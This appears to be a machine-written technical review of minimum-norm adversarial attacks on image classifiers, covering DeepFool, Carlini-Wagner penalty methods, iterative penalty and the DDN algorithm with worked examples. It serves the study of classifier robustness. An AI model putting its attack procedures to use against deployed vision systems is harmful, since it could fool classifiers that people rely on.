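# Finding minimal adversarial perturbations: decoupled direction and norm attacks, interior-point methods, and when each converges

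## The smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, and what it means to converge to it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after they changed photographs by amounts too small to notice and got an image classifier to label all of them "ostrich". The minimal adversarial perturbation of an image is the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. Its size is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and researchers use that distance to measure how robust the classifier is at that image.

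Computing the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly takes too long for large networks, so researchers estimate it by optimisation. Penalty methods add a weighted term to the objective that penalises perturbations that don't yet fool the classifier. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation by separate rules. Interior-point methods keep the search strictly inside its constraints. All three address the same optimisation problem, but it isn't obvious what counts as converging to its solution.

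### The problem

A classifier with K classes turns an image x, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the logits. A last step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the largest logit is the answer. For an image whose correct class is y, the margin function is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x) over all j ≠ y.

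It is positive where the classifier is right, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. The minimal adversarial perturbation solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The second condition, the box constraint, requires every perturbed pixel to have a valid value. Allowing a tie (m = 0) guarantees that a smallest solution exists whenever the box contains any solution, though a working attack has to go slightly past the tie. Several solutions may share the smallest length, as Szegedy and colleagues noted when they first posed the problem.

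Two norms dominate the literature. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that, on the 0-to-1 scale, switching one grey pixel from fully on to fully off gives a distance of 1 in either norm. The norms differ once more than one pixel value changes, so a distance is meaningless unless its norm is given. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, and changing every one of them by 0.03 gives a distance of 0.03 in l∞ and about 1.66 in l2.

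The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen class. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proves that the untargeted distance is the smallest, over all wrong classes j, of the distances to the nearest point where f_j equals f_y. One can therefore run a targeted search for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation, but this is slow with 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate version of this per-class search.

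In practice, it is more common to ask whether any misclassified point lies within a fixed budget ε. The search then lowers the probability of the correct class while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DDN, explains why this is easier than the minimum-norm problem. When a gradient step makes δ too long, a projection brings it back within the budget. With an l2 budget of 0.2, for example, a perturbation (0.3, 0.4) of length 0.5 shrinks to (0.12, 0.16). The minimum-norm problem has no such shortcut because its constraint is on the network's output. Projecting a point onto the misclassified region means finding the nearest misclassified point, which is the original problem.

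A minimum-norm attack takes more trouble but gives more information, because the distances from one run give the share of images that survive at every ε, whereas a fixed-budget search needs a fresh run for each ε. The choice of ε can also change how defences rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε away from the value that a standard leaderboard uses for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

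### The affine case

If the margin function is affine, m(x) = w·x + b, the problem has an exact answer. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change to ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Cancelling the margin therefore takes a perturbation of length at least

m(x) / ‖w‖_q,

and a perturbation in the right direction attains this bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the short proof. For l2 distance one divides the margin by the l2 norm of the gradient w; for l∞ distance, by the sum of its absolute entries.

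A classifier of two-pixel images might have the margin m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which is 1 at x = (0.6, 0.3). The gradient (3, 4) has l2 norm 5, so the l2 distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2. The minimal l2 perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which moves the image to (0.48, 0.14) and brings the margin to zero. In l∞ the distance is 1/7, about 0.143, and both pixels drop by that amount.

The box constraint can change the minimal perturbation. At x = (1, 0), one white pixel and one black, the margin is again 1 and the formula again gives a distance of 0.2, but its solution (0.88, −0.16) has a pixel value below 0, which the box doesn't allow. Clipping that pixel to 0 leaves a margin of 0.64, so the image is still classified correctly. The true solution within the box keeps the black pixel at 0 and darkens the white one to 0.667, at a distance of 0.333.

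With more than two classes, we compute the ratio for each wrong class and take the smallest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that scores 1.0 below the top class with a gradient norm of 5 is 0.2 away, while one that scores 1.5 below with a gradient norm of 10 is 0.15 away.

This formula is sometimes exact for real networks too. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is affine within each of many small regions of the input space. Croce and colleagues prove that if the affine solution, computed without the box, is no farther away than the edge of the region containing x, it is the global minimum. If the edge is nearer, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the true distance. In normally trained networks, the regions are too small for either result to be of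 much use. In networks trained to have larger regions, this check determined the exact minimum for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

### DeepFool: repeating the affine step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the affine formula into an attack. At the current point xᵢ, DeepFool replaces the network by its linear approximation, picks the class with the smallest ratio of score gap to gradient norm, and moves to the boundary of the approximation. With m standing for the gap to that class, the l2 step is

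xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − m(xᵢ) ∇m(xᵢ) / ‖∇m(xᵢ)‖².

It repeats until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure of crossing. Fewer than three steps usually suffice.

In the two-class case this is Newton's method for finding a zero of m, so it is fast but does not take the length of the total perturbation into account. Each step is the shortest way from the current point to a linearised boundary, but the sum of several such steps need not be the shortest way from the original image to the true boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation".

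When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can return a perturbation well above the minimum size. Suppose the margin is m(δ) = 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², where δ is the perturbation from the original image, and ignore the box constraint. The gradient at the original image is (−1, 0), so DeepFool steps to (1, 0). The margin there is zero, so the attack stops at a distance of 1. But the boundary bends back towards the image on both sides, and its nearest points are (0.25, 0.61) and (0.25, −0.61), at a distance of 0.66.

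### The perpendicularity condition

How would one recognise a minimum? It must lie on the boundary. If a misclassified point lay strictly beyond it, then somewhere on the straight line back to x the margin would pass through zero, and that point would be closer. (The box does no harm to this argument, because the whole line stays inside it.)

The second condition comes from calculus. Where the boundary is smooth and no pixel has hit the edge of the box, an l2 minimum satisfies

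δ = −λ ∇m(x + δ) for some λ > 0.

The gradient of m is perpendicular to the boundary, and the smallest perturbation must be too, since otherwise one could move along the boundary and get closer to x. Both points (0.25, ±0.61) meet this condition. The boxed solution at (1, 0) in the affine example doesn't have to, because the black pixel can't get any darker, so its perturbation is (−0.333, 0) even though the gradient is (3, 4). In l∞, the condition is instead that all the pixels that affect m and are still free to move change by the same amount.

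Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool against both conditions in *SuperDeepFool*. Its perturbations overshoot the boundary modestly. On CIFAR-10, most could be shortened by about a tenth before they stopped fooling a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. DeepFool does much worse on direction. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient should be 1, but it was 0.89 for the small network LeNet and 0.14 for the ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of about 82 degrees, so the perturbation is nearly parallel to the boundary when it should be perpendicular.

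SuperDeepFool corrects this by alternating two steps. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then takes the gradient w at the point reached and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along w. This shortens the perturbation and usually returns the point to the correct side of the boundary, so DeepFool runs again. The cosine on the ResNet-18 rose to 0.72. On a larger network, a Wide ResNet, trimming DeepFool's overshoot with a line search reduced its distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same trimming reached 0.09, so most of DeepFool's excess distance comes from its direction rather than its overshoot.

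A cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, which does not prove that the attack has reached a minimum. Part of the angle may arise because the boundary of a ReLU network has creases, and the nearest point can lie on a crease, where no single perpendicular exists. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if the gradient varies smoothly, never gets too small, and the boundary is close enough. They also prove that repeating the projection step alone either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks it to zero. They do not prove that alternating the two kinds of step converges.

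*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) addresses the same fault differently. Its attack, FAB, projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearised boundary, then moves to a weighted mixture of the two projections, which pulls the search back towards the original. Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues. It also includes the box constraint when computing the projection, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards, which failed at (1, 0) above.

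### Four things called convergence

Papers on these attacks use the word "converge" for at least four different events.

1. The attack found a misclassified point. One evaluation of the network settles this, along with a check that the point is inside the box. If the result has to be a real image file, the check should come after rounding to 256 grey levels.
2. The iterates stopped moving. The attack can measure this as well, but it is weak evidence of anything. A schedule that shrinks the step size fast enough will halt any search, wherever it happens to be.
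3. The attack reached a local minimum, so that no misclassified point in the immediate neighbourhood is closer to the original image. An attack can check this in part.
4. The attack reached the global minimum, and its distance is the true distance. From scores and gradients at the points it has visited, an attack cannot check this.

DeepFool's claim to converge in under three steps is a claim of the first kind.

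The available test for a local minimum is to check the two conditions above, that the margin is zero and the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, which requires computing one gradient. Where the boundary is smooth and the box constraint is inactive, every local minimum passes this test, but so can other points. In the curved example, DeepFool's answer (1, 0) meets both conditions, yet moving along the boundary in either direction brings it closer to the image. SuperDeepFool's projection would leave that point where it is. Distinguishing such a point from a real minimum requires information about curvature, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels means a matrix with about 150,000 rows. Even that matrix would not help much on a ReLU network, where the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and all the bending happens at the creases.

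An attack cannot guarantee that it has found the global minimum, because another part of the boundary may lie closer in a direction it never searched, and measurements along the search path cannot rule that out. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Proof has to come from a separate method, either the linear-region test of Croce and colleagues where it applies, or an exact solver of the kind used in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), which proved minima on small digit-recognition networks but sometimes ran out of time even there. Getting the same distance from several random starting points is encouraging but doesn't prove that the distance is minimal. Scionis and colleagues observe that minimum-norm attacks still lack a measure of their own effectiveness, and that two configurations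 of one solver can return different distances for the same image.

### Bounds from above and below

An attack that converges only in the first sense still gives an upper bound on the true distance. Its *attack distance* is the length of the shortest misclassified perturbation it found, and the true distance is the smallest over all misclassified points, so the attack distance is always at least as large. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) explains this for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. A bad attack gives a loose bound, but the bound is still valid. An attack that finds no misclassified point gives no bound, and this failure is easy to mistake for evidence that the network is robust.

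A *certified radius* bounds the true distance from below. It comes with a proof that no misclassified point lies within that distance of x. One way to get such a proof, set out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), resembles the affine formula: divide the margin by the steepest slope m can have anywhere nearby, in place of its slope at x. In the curved example the slope stays below 2.13 within 0.47 of the image, so over that distance the margin cannot fall by more than 0.47 × 2.13 = 1.0, which is all the margin there is. Hence

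certified radius 0.47 ≤ true distance 0.66 ≤ attack distance 1.

The plain affine estimate uses the slope at x and gives 1 here, which is too large. It can be too small when the boundary bends the other way, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The chain holds only if all three numbers refer to the same norm and the same constraints. Dropping the box constraint admits more perturbations, so the minimum distance without the box is never larger than the minimum distance with it. A certificate proved without the box therefore remains valid with it, but an attack distance found without the box can be smaller than the minimum distance with it. In the two-pixel example, the attack without the box finds a distance of 0.2, although no valid image closer than 0.333 changes the answer.

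In the curved example, the certificate covers 71% of the distance, and most of the gap between 0.47 and 1 comes from the attack. But in practice we see only the two ends of the chain, and from 0.47 and 1 alone we would conclude that the certificate covers less than half the distance.

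## Penalty methods and the search for the right constant

Unlike DeepFool, which ignores the total length of the perturbation, penalty methods include that length in the objective. They drop the misclassification constraint and minimise the sum of two terms, one penalising the length of the perturbation and the other penalising correct classification. A constant c sets their relative weight, and most of the computation in a penalty attack goes into finding a good c.

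### From L-BFGS to the margin loss

The first attack of this kind, by Szegedy and colleagues, looks for a perturbation that produces a chosen target class t. It minimises

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The loss is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class t. The optimiser, L-BFGS-B, estimates curvature from recent gradients and handles the box constraint directly. The attack repeats the minimisation for different values of c. Szegedy and colleagues note that this would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but the loss is generally not convex for neural networks.

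In this formula c multiplies the length, so a larger c gives a shorter perturbation. The line search should therefore look for the largest c that still produces the target class, not the minimum c as the paper states. For example, if a two-pixel classifier has margin m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the image (0.6, 0.3) is 0.2 from the decision boundary. With two classes the cross-entropy is ln(1 + eᵐ), and the minimiser has length 0.37 for c = 1.5, 0.28 for c = 2 and 0.20 for c = 2.5, the only value that gives the minimal perturbation. At c = 3 the length is 0.12 and the attack fails.

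Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term and compared seven candidates for it. The untargeted form of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, m(x + δ)),

where m is the margin function. The second term falls to zero at the decision boundary and stays there, so going deeper into the wrong class brings no reward.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with random target classes, the margin computed from logits produced an adversarial example every time, while the same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases. Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit changes almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The search can leave the original image only if c exceeds 1 divided by the gradient norm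 there. For one probability-based cost, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore needs a constant of about a million to start moving, which is far too large for the rest of the way.

For the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner use a change of variable. They write each perturbed pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w freely with Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradients. The attack is about as strong without the change of variable. With the logit margin, the average l2 distance was 3.47 with it and 3.41 when they instead clipped the pixels after every step. Clipping inside the objective was worse, at 4.11, because a pixel that has gone past its limit has zero gradient and can get stuck there.

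In the comparison of the seven objective functions, each attack used binary search to test 20 values of c and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value, which required up to 200,000 gradient computations.

### The threshold in the affine case

The effect of c is easiest to see with the plain norm in place of its square:

‖δ‖ + c · max(0, m(x + δ)).

At the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.3), the margin is 1 and its gradient has norm 5. A perturbation of length t lowers the margin by at most 5t, so the best objective value for each length is

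t + c(1 − 5t) for t ≤ 0.2, and t for t > 0.2.

Until the perturbation reaches the boundary at t = 0.2, each unit of length adds 1 to the norm term and takes 5c off the penalty term. If c is below 1/5, the objective rises with length, so the minimiser is no perturbation. If c is above 1/5, the objective falls until t = 0.2 and rises from there, so the minimiser is the exact boundary point, whether c is 0.21 or 100. At c = 1/5, every length from 0 to 0.2 minimises the objective.

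In general the threshold is 1 divided by the gradient norm. It equals the distance in this example only because the margin is 1. If the margin were 2, the distance would be 0.4 and the threshold would still be 0.2.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter on constrained optimisation, calls a penalty exact if a finite constant c is enough to recover the true solution. It gives a theorem, which also covers curved boundaries, that under standard conditions a strict local solution of the constrained problem is a local minimiser of the penalised problem for every c above the largest Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the minimum perturbation length grows as the constraint tightens. Brau and colleagues show that for this problem it is 1/‖∇m‖, where the gradient is taken at the nearest boundary point.

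An exact penalty needs a corner at the boundary. Suppose we square the margin term in the example and minimise t + c(1 − 5t)². The minimiser leaves a margin of 1/(10c), which is positive for every finite c, so the network still gives the correct answer however large c is. A smooth penalty flattens out near the boundary, so the norm term stops the search just short of it.

Carlini and Wagner's final attack squares the norm, which keeps the corner but changes the minimiser when the constant c is below the threshold. In the affine example, the minimiser's length is then 5c/2, so it is halfway to the boundary at c = 0.04 and reaches it at c = 0.08. The threshold is now twice the distance to the boundary divided by the gradient norm, so it depends on both that distance and the steepness of the margin at the boundary.

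### Why each image needs its own constant

Both thresholds depend on the boundary point the attack is trying to find, so nobody can compute them in advance. They differ between images even when the network is affine and its gradient is constant. At the image (1, 0), for example, the black pixel can't get any darker, so only the white pixel can lower the margin. The margin then falls at a rate of 3 instead of 5, so the threshold for the plain norm rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

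When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the best constant varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger constants. This would follow from the formula if such training moves the boundary farther away and makes the margin less steep.

When the boundary is curved, a constant large enough to make the true minimum a solution may still be too small to start the search. In the curved example, with margin 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², the gradient norm is 2.65 at the nearest boundary points and 1 at the original image. The nearest points are therefore local minimisers of the penalised objective once c exceeds 0.38, but a search that starts at the original image doesn't move until c exceeds 1. At c = 0.7, the objective is lower at the nearest boundary points (0.66) than at the original image (0.70), but gradient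 descent stays at the original image because a small first step increases the norm by more than it reduces the penalty.

With c slightly above 1 and a small random nudge sideways, the search moves out to the boundary and then follows it to the minimum, at a distance of 0.66. DeepFool stopped at a distance of 1 on this example. The penalty method does better because its objective still includes the norm when the search reaches the boundary.

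Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. When they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest found with any constant in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. This is a good rule of thumb, though for some images a larger constant gives a noticeably shorter perturbation.

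The search over c also makes the attack slow. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run the full attack, which reached an average l2 distance of 0.47. With one fixed constant and 100 steps, the average was 0.99. When they divided the 100 steps among four constants, it rose to 1.58, because 25 steps are too few for any one constant. Augmented Lagrangian attacks avoid a separate run for each constant by adjusting the penalty weight during a single run.

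### What goes wrong when the constant is too large

In theory, every constant above the threshold has the same minimiser, but large constants gave longer perturbations because gradient descent converges poorly near the corner in the objective.

On the affine example with the plain norm, gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.001 oscillates around the boundary forever. While the classifier's answer is still correct, each step lengthens the perturbation by 0.001 × (5c − 1). Past the boundary only the norm has a gradient, so each step shortens the perturbation by 0.001. With c = 10 the outward step is 0.049, and the perturbation reaches 0.196 after four steps and 0.245 after five. It then shrinks for 46 steps until it has just recrossed the boundary, and the next step lengthens it to 0.248. With c = 1 the outward step is only 0.004, so the swings are about a twelfth of the size.

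An attack can reduce this problem by shrinking its steps over time or by keeping the shortest misclassified perturbation it has visited. In the affine example, keeping the shortest one is enough, because the search passes within 0.001 of the boundary on every return. On a real network, a large c also affects the direction of the search. The early steps follow whichever direction lowers the margin fastest, with almost no influence from the length penalty, and can end at a part of the boundary that is farther from the input than the nearest one.

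Adam reduces the oscillation because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a large c no longer lengthens the outward steps. But after the crossing, the average still includes the earlier large gradients, which makes the first steps back very short.

### The iterative penalty procedure

To test faster estimators, Brau and colleagues computed a reference distance for each image with a penalty method they call iterative penalty. It uses l2 distance and leaves out the box constraint.

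1. Choose a constant c and minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max(0, m(x + δ)) using Adam with default settings, for at most 10,000 iterations.
2. Stop the run as soon as the margin is zero or negative but above −0.00005. The run has then converged. If this never happens, it has not converged.
3. Start the search for c with a lower limit of 0, where the minimiser is no perturbation, and an upper limit of 100, which is large enough that the runs don't converge.
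4. Try the midpoint of the two limits. If the run doesn't converge, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. If it converges, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit.
5. Stop after 12 bisections.

This allows up to 120,000 iterations per image. In the journal version of the paper, Brau and colleagues report averages of about 30,000 to 51,000 network evaluations, depending on the dataset.

The stopping band guarantees that the final image is misclassified and very close to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, an image with a margin of −0.00005 is only 0.00001 past the boundary. But the test checks only the margin, so a run ends at the first iterate in the band, even if the perturbation is far from perpendicular to the boundary and could be shortened by moving the image along it. A run that has "converged" therefore may not have reached a local minimum, and different constants above the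 threshold can give different distances.

The bisection rule in step 4 lowers c whenever a run fails this test. That is the right response when c is too large and the search keeps jumping over the band. But a run also fails when c is too small, because the perturbation stays at or near zero and the margin stays positive. Lowering c then makes every later run fail for the same reason. For example, if an image needs a constant between 3.5 and 6, the procedure tries 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, which are all too large, then 3.125, which is too small, and after that only smaller values.

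Even when a run converges, the rule changes c in the wrong direction. It raises c, so the search approaches the largest constant that still converges, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest that succeeds. The rule would make sense if c multiplied the norm, as it does in the formula of Szegedy and colleagues and in the general formula earlier in Brau and colleagues' paper. Too large a constant would then leave the image unperturbed, and the best choice would be the largest one that succeeds. But a lower limit of 0 yields no perturbation only if c multiplies the margin.

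The fix is to adjust c after each run according to the sign of the final margin. If the margin is positive, the search raises c. If it is zero or negative, the search records the distance and lowers c. After the last run, it returns the perturbation with the smallest recorded distance.

The journal version repeats the rule unchanged. Yet it reports shorter average distances for iterative penalty than for DeepFool and DDN on all four datasets, so the code may well do something more sensible than the text describes. The averages are only weak evidence, because they leave out images on which a method did not converge. The distances are valid upper bounds whether or not the code matches the text.

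### "Ground truth" without a proof

Brau and colleagues call the result of this procedure the ground-truth distance, but the procedure does not prove that this is the global minimum, however many constants it tries. In the journal version, they report that DeepFool or DDN found a slightly shorter perturbation for a few images, so they redefined the ground truth as the smallest of the three distances. This is a better estimate, but it is still only an upper bound.

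*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* uses the same phrase for something much stronger, a minimum that an exact solver has proved. Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting from random points near the original image to avoid bad local minima, but in that paper's comparison with proved minima, random steps before gradient descent didn't help significantly. A small step towards the proved minimum did lead gradient descent to it, but that direction isn't available to an attack in advance.

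### Two meanings of IP

Brau and colleagues abbreviate iterative penalty as "IP" in their tables. In optimisation, "IP" usually stands for interior point, a different method that approaches the boundary from the opposite side.

The iterative penalty method starts from the original image, which the network classifies correctly. This point is infeasible because the constraint requires the network to misclassify the image. The penalty pushes the search towards the decision boundary from the correctly classified side, so a search that is stopped too early may not produce an adversarial example.

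An interior-point method starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and shortens the perturbation from there. Such methods partly rely on the logarithmic barrier, which *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* describes as a logarithmic term in the objective that keeps feasible iterates from getting too close to the edge of the feasible region. Here that edge is the decision boundary. The logarithmic term grows without limit there, so the search stays on the misclassified side and can be stopped at any time with a valid adversarial example, though the perturbation may still be long. An iterative penalty method, by contrast, needs only the original image to start.

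## The decoupled direction and norm attack step by step

The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues stores the length of the perturbation as a separate number, the radius ε, and has no penalty constant to search for. The gradient determines only the perturbation's direction. The radius shrinks if the classifier is currently wrong and grows otherwise.

Like a fixed-budget attack, DDN controls the length by rescaling the perturbation, but it changes the budget at every step.

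### One iteration

The attack starts from the original image, with δ = 0 and ε = 1. Each iteration does the following.

1. Run the network forwards and backwards at x + δ. This gives the classifier's answer and the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss.
2. Divide g by its l2 norm, so that only its direction is left.
3. Add α times this unit vector to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the answer in step 1 was wrong, and by 1 + γ if it was right.
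5. Rescale δ to length ε, which projects it onto the sphere of that radius.
6. Clip x + δ to the box: pixel values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
7. Round each pixel value to the nearest of 256 grey levels, so that the result is a real image file.

The attack returns the shortest misclassified perturbation it visited. In pseudocode, with K iterations:

```
δ ← 0;  ε ← 1;  best ← none
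for k = 1, …, K:
    wrong ← (answer at x + δ) ≠ y
    if wrong and δ is shorter than best:  best ← δ
    g ← gradient of cross-entropy(x + δ, y)
    δ ← δ + α_k · g / ‖g‖
    if wrong:  ε ← (1 − γ) · ε
    else:      ε ← (1 + γ) · ε
    δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖
    δ ← round(clip(x + δ, 0, 1)) − x
test the last x + δ in the same way and return best
```

For a targeted attack, y is the target class, the step goes against the gradient, and the test is whether the classifier predicts y.

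Each iteration computes one gradient. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varies greatly during the search, but this does not harm DDN because step 2 discards it. The loss also has no upper limit, so in a penalty method it can outweigh the norm term. DDN avoids this problem because its radius depends only on the predicted class.

With two classes, the normalised gradient points in the direction in which the margin function falls fastest. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a sum over all the wrong classes, each weighted by its current probability. If two wrong classes are about equally likely, the step goes between their boundaries.

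The paper's printed algorithm differs from its description in the text. In the description, which the pseudocode above follows, each step starts from the projected point. The printed algorithm instead adds each step to a running sum of all earlier steps, and the projection never shortens that sum. Over 100 iterations the sum can reach a length of about 50, so the small steps at the end would hardly change its direction. The described version makes more sense because its last steps can still correct the direction.

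### How the direction turns

Steps 3 and 5 together rotate the perturbation. The earlier curved example, with margin m(δ) = 1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂², shows how this helps. We ignore the box and the rounding.

Suppose the current perturbation δ is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and a margin of −0.52. The margin falls fastest in the direction (1, 2.4), or (0.385, 0.923) after normalisation. A step of size 0.5 in that direction moves δ to (0.992, 1.062). Because the image was already misclassified before the step, the radius drops to 0.95, and projecting δ to that length gives (0.649, 0.694). The perturbation is now 5% shorter, yet the margin has fallen to −0.61, which puts the image further into the wrong class. The angle between δ and the first axis grew from 37 to 47 degrees, and this turn lowered the margin by more than the shortening raised it.

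δ stops turning when the gradient is parallel to it, which is the perpendicularity condition for a local minimum. A step then only lengthens δ, and the projection undoes the lengthening. On the sphere of radius 0.66, the true distance, this happens at (0.25, 0.61), where the sphere touches the boundary, and from then on only the radius changes.

A search that starts exactly at the original image has no sideways gradient in this example, so DDN would move straight along the first axis and return a distance of 1, as DeepFool did. This result depends on starting exactly there, because any sideways component, however small, grows from step to step as long as the radius is above 0.25.

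### The radius rule on an affine classifier

With two classes and an affine margin, the first gradient gives the right direction, so we can study the radius rule by itself. Suppose the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5, γ = 0.05, and the perturbation already points in the right direction at radius 1. The classifier is then wrong whenever the radius exceeds 0.5.

| Iteration | Radius | Classifier's answer |
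|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | wrong |
| 13 | 0.513 | wrong |
| 14 | 0.488 | right |
| 15 | 0.512 | wrong |
| 16 | 0.486 | right |
| 33 | 0.5007 | wrong |
| 34 | 0.4756 | right |
| 35 | 0.4994 | right |
| 36 | 0.5244 | wrong |
| 74 | 0.50002 | wrong |

Fourteen reductions take the radius from 1 to 0.95¹⁴ = 0.488, just inside the boundary. The radius then alternately rises and falls. Because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, each pair of steps lowers it by a quarter of a percent, and the misclassified radii fall slowly from 0.513 to 0.5007. At iteration 35 an increase fails to reach the boundary, so the radius increases again, to 0.5244, and a new descent begins.

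A step that crosses the boundary upward multiplies a radius below 0.5 by 1.05, so the radius never lands above 0.525, an overshoot of 5%. From there, successive peaks fall over about 40 iterations to within 0.25% of the boundary. The radius never settles, but the shortest misclassified perturbation found so far improves. Here it is 0.13% too long after 33 iterations and 0.003% too long after 74.

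The actual attack first tests the unperturbed image, which the classifier gets right, so its first radius is 1.05. In the example, the two sequences agree from iteration 15 on, because by then each contains one increase and fourteen reductions.

A smaller γ makes the search more precise but slower. With γ = 0.01, a step up and a step down would together lower the radius by only 0.01%, but halving the radius would take 69 iterations. Liu and Cao (2021), in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, vary γ during the attack. They raise it when the last two points were both misclassified or both classified correctly, and lower it when the two results differ, because the search has then just crossed the boundary. They report distances as good as DDN's or better with up to 30% fewer iterations. They also consider it a defect that the radius drifts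 slowly downward when steps up and down alternate. Rony and colleagues present the same drift as an advantage because it gives a finer search, and in the affine example they are right.

In 100 iterations, the radius can shrink by at most a factor of 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006 or grow by at most 1.05¹⁰⁰ = 131. The lower limit is where γ = 0.05 comes from. In an 8-bit image, the smallest possible change is one pixel value by 1/255. To find it, the radius has to get below 1.5/255, or 0.0059, since anything larger in a single pixel value would round to two grey levels. Starting from 1 with 100 iterations, this requires a γ of about 0.05. (Strictly it requires 0.0501, and the first step upwards raises this a little more, but few real images are that close to the boundary.)

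### Clipping and rounding

Steps 6 and 7 come after the projection, so the perturbation that DDN tests usually does not have length ε. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because DDN adjusts the radius based on how the classifier labels the clipped image.

The two-pixel classifier with margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 shows this at the image (1, 0). A step against the gradient lowers both pixels, but clipping cancels the change to the black one. At a radius of 0.5, the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4) is clipped to (−0.3, 0). The margin is then still 0.1, so DDN keeps raising the radius until the change to the white pixel alone brings the margin to zero. This happens at a distance of 0.333, which is the true minimum within the box.

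Rounding matters more for large images. A rounded perturbation changes each pixel value by at least 1/255 or not at all. Rony and colleagues attacked a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes images with 268,203 pixel values, and the average perturbation had an l2 norm of about 0.36. A rounded perturbation of that length can alter at most about 8,500 values, or 3%. Without rounding, the same length could be spread over the whole image in changes of less than a fifth of a grey level. The smallest rounded perturbation can therefore be noticeably longer than the smallest unrounded one, so distances found with and without rounding are not directly comparable.

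### Settings

Rony and colleagues start with a step size of 1 and reduce it to 0.01 by cosine annealing, which follows half a cosine wave. The step size falls slowly at first, reaches about 0.5 halfway through and levels off at the end. They tested budgets of 100, 300 and 1,000 iterations.

A step of a given size turns a short perturbation more than a long one. At a radius of 0.15, which is typical for an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a step of length 1 nearly replaces the old direction with the latest gradient, while the final steps of 0.01 each turn the perturbation by at most 4 degrees. At a radius of 1.4, typical for MNIST, the final steps each turn it by at most 0.4 degrees, so the direction barely changes by then.

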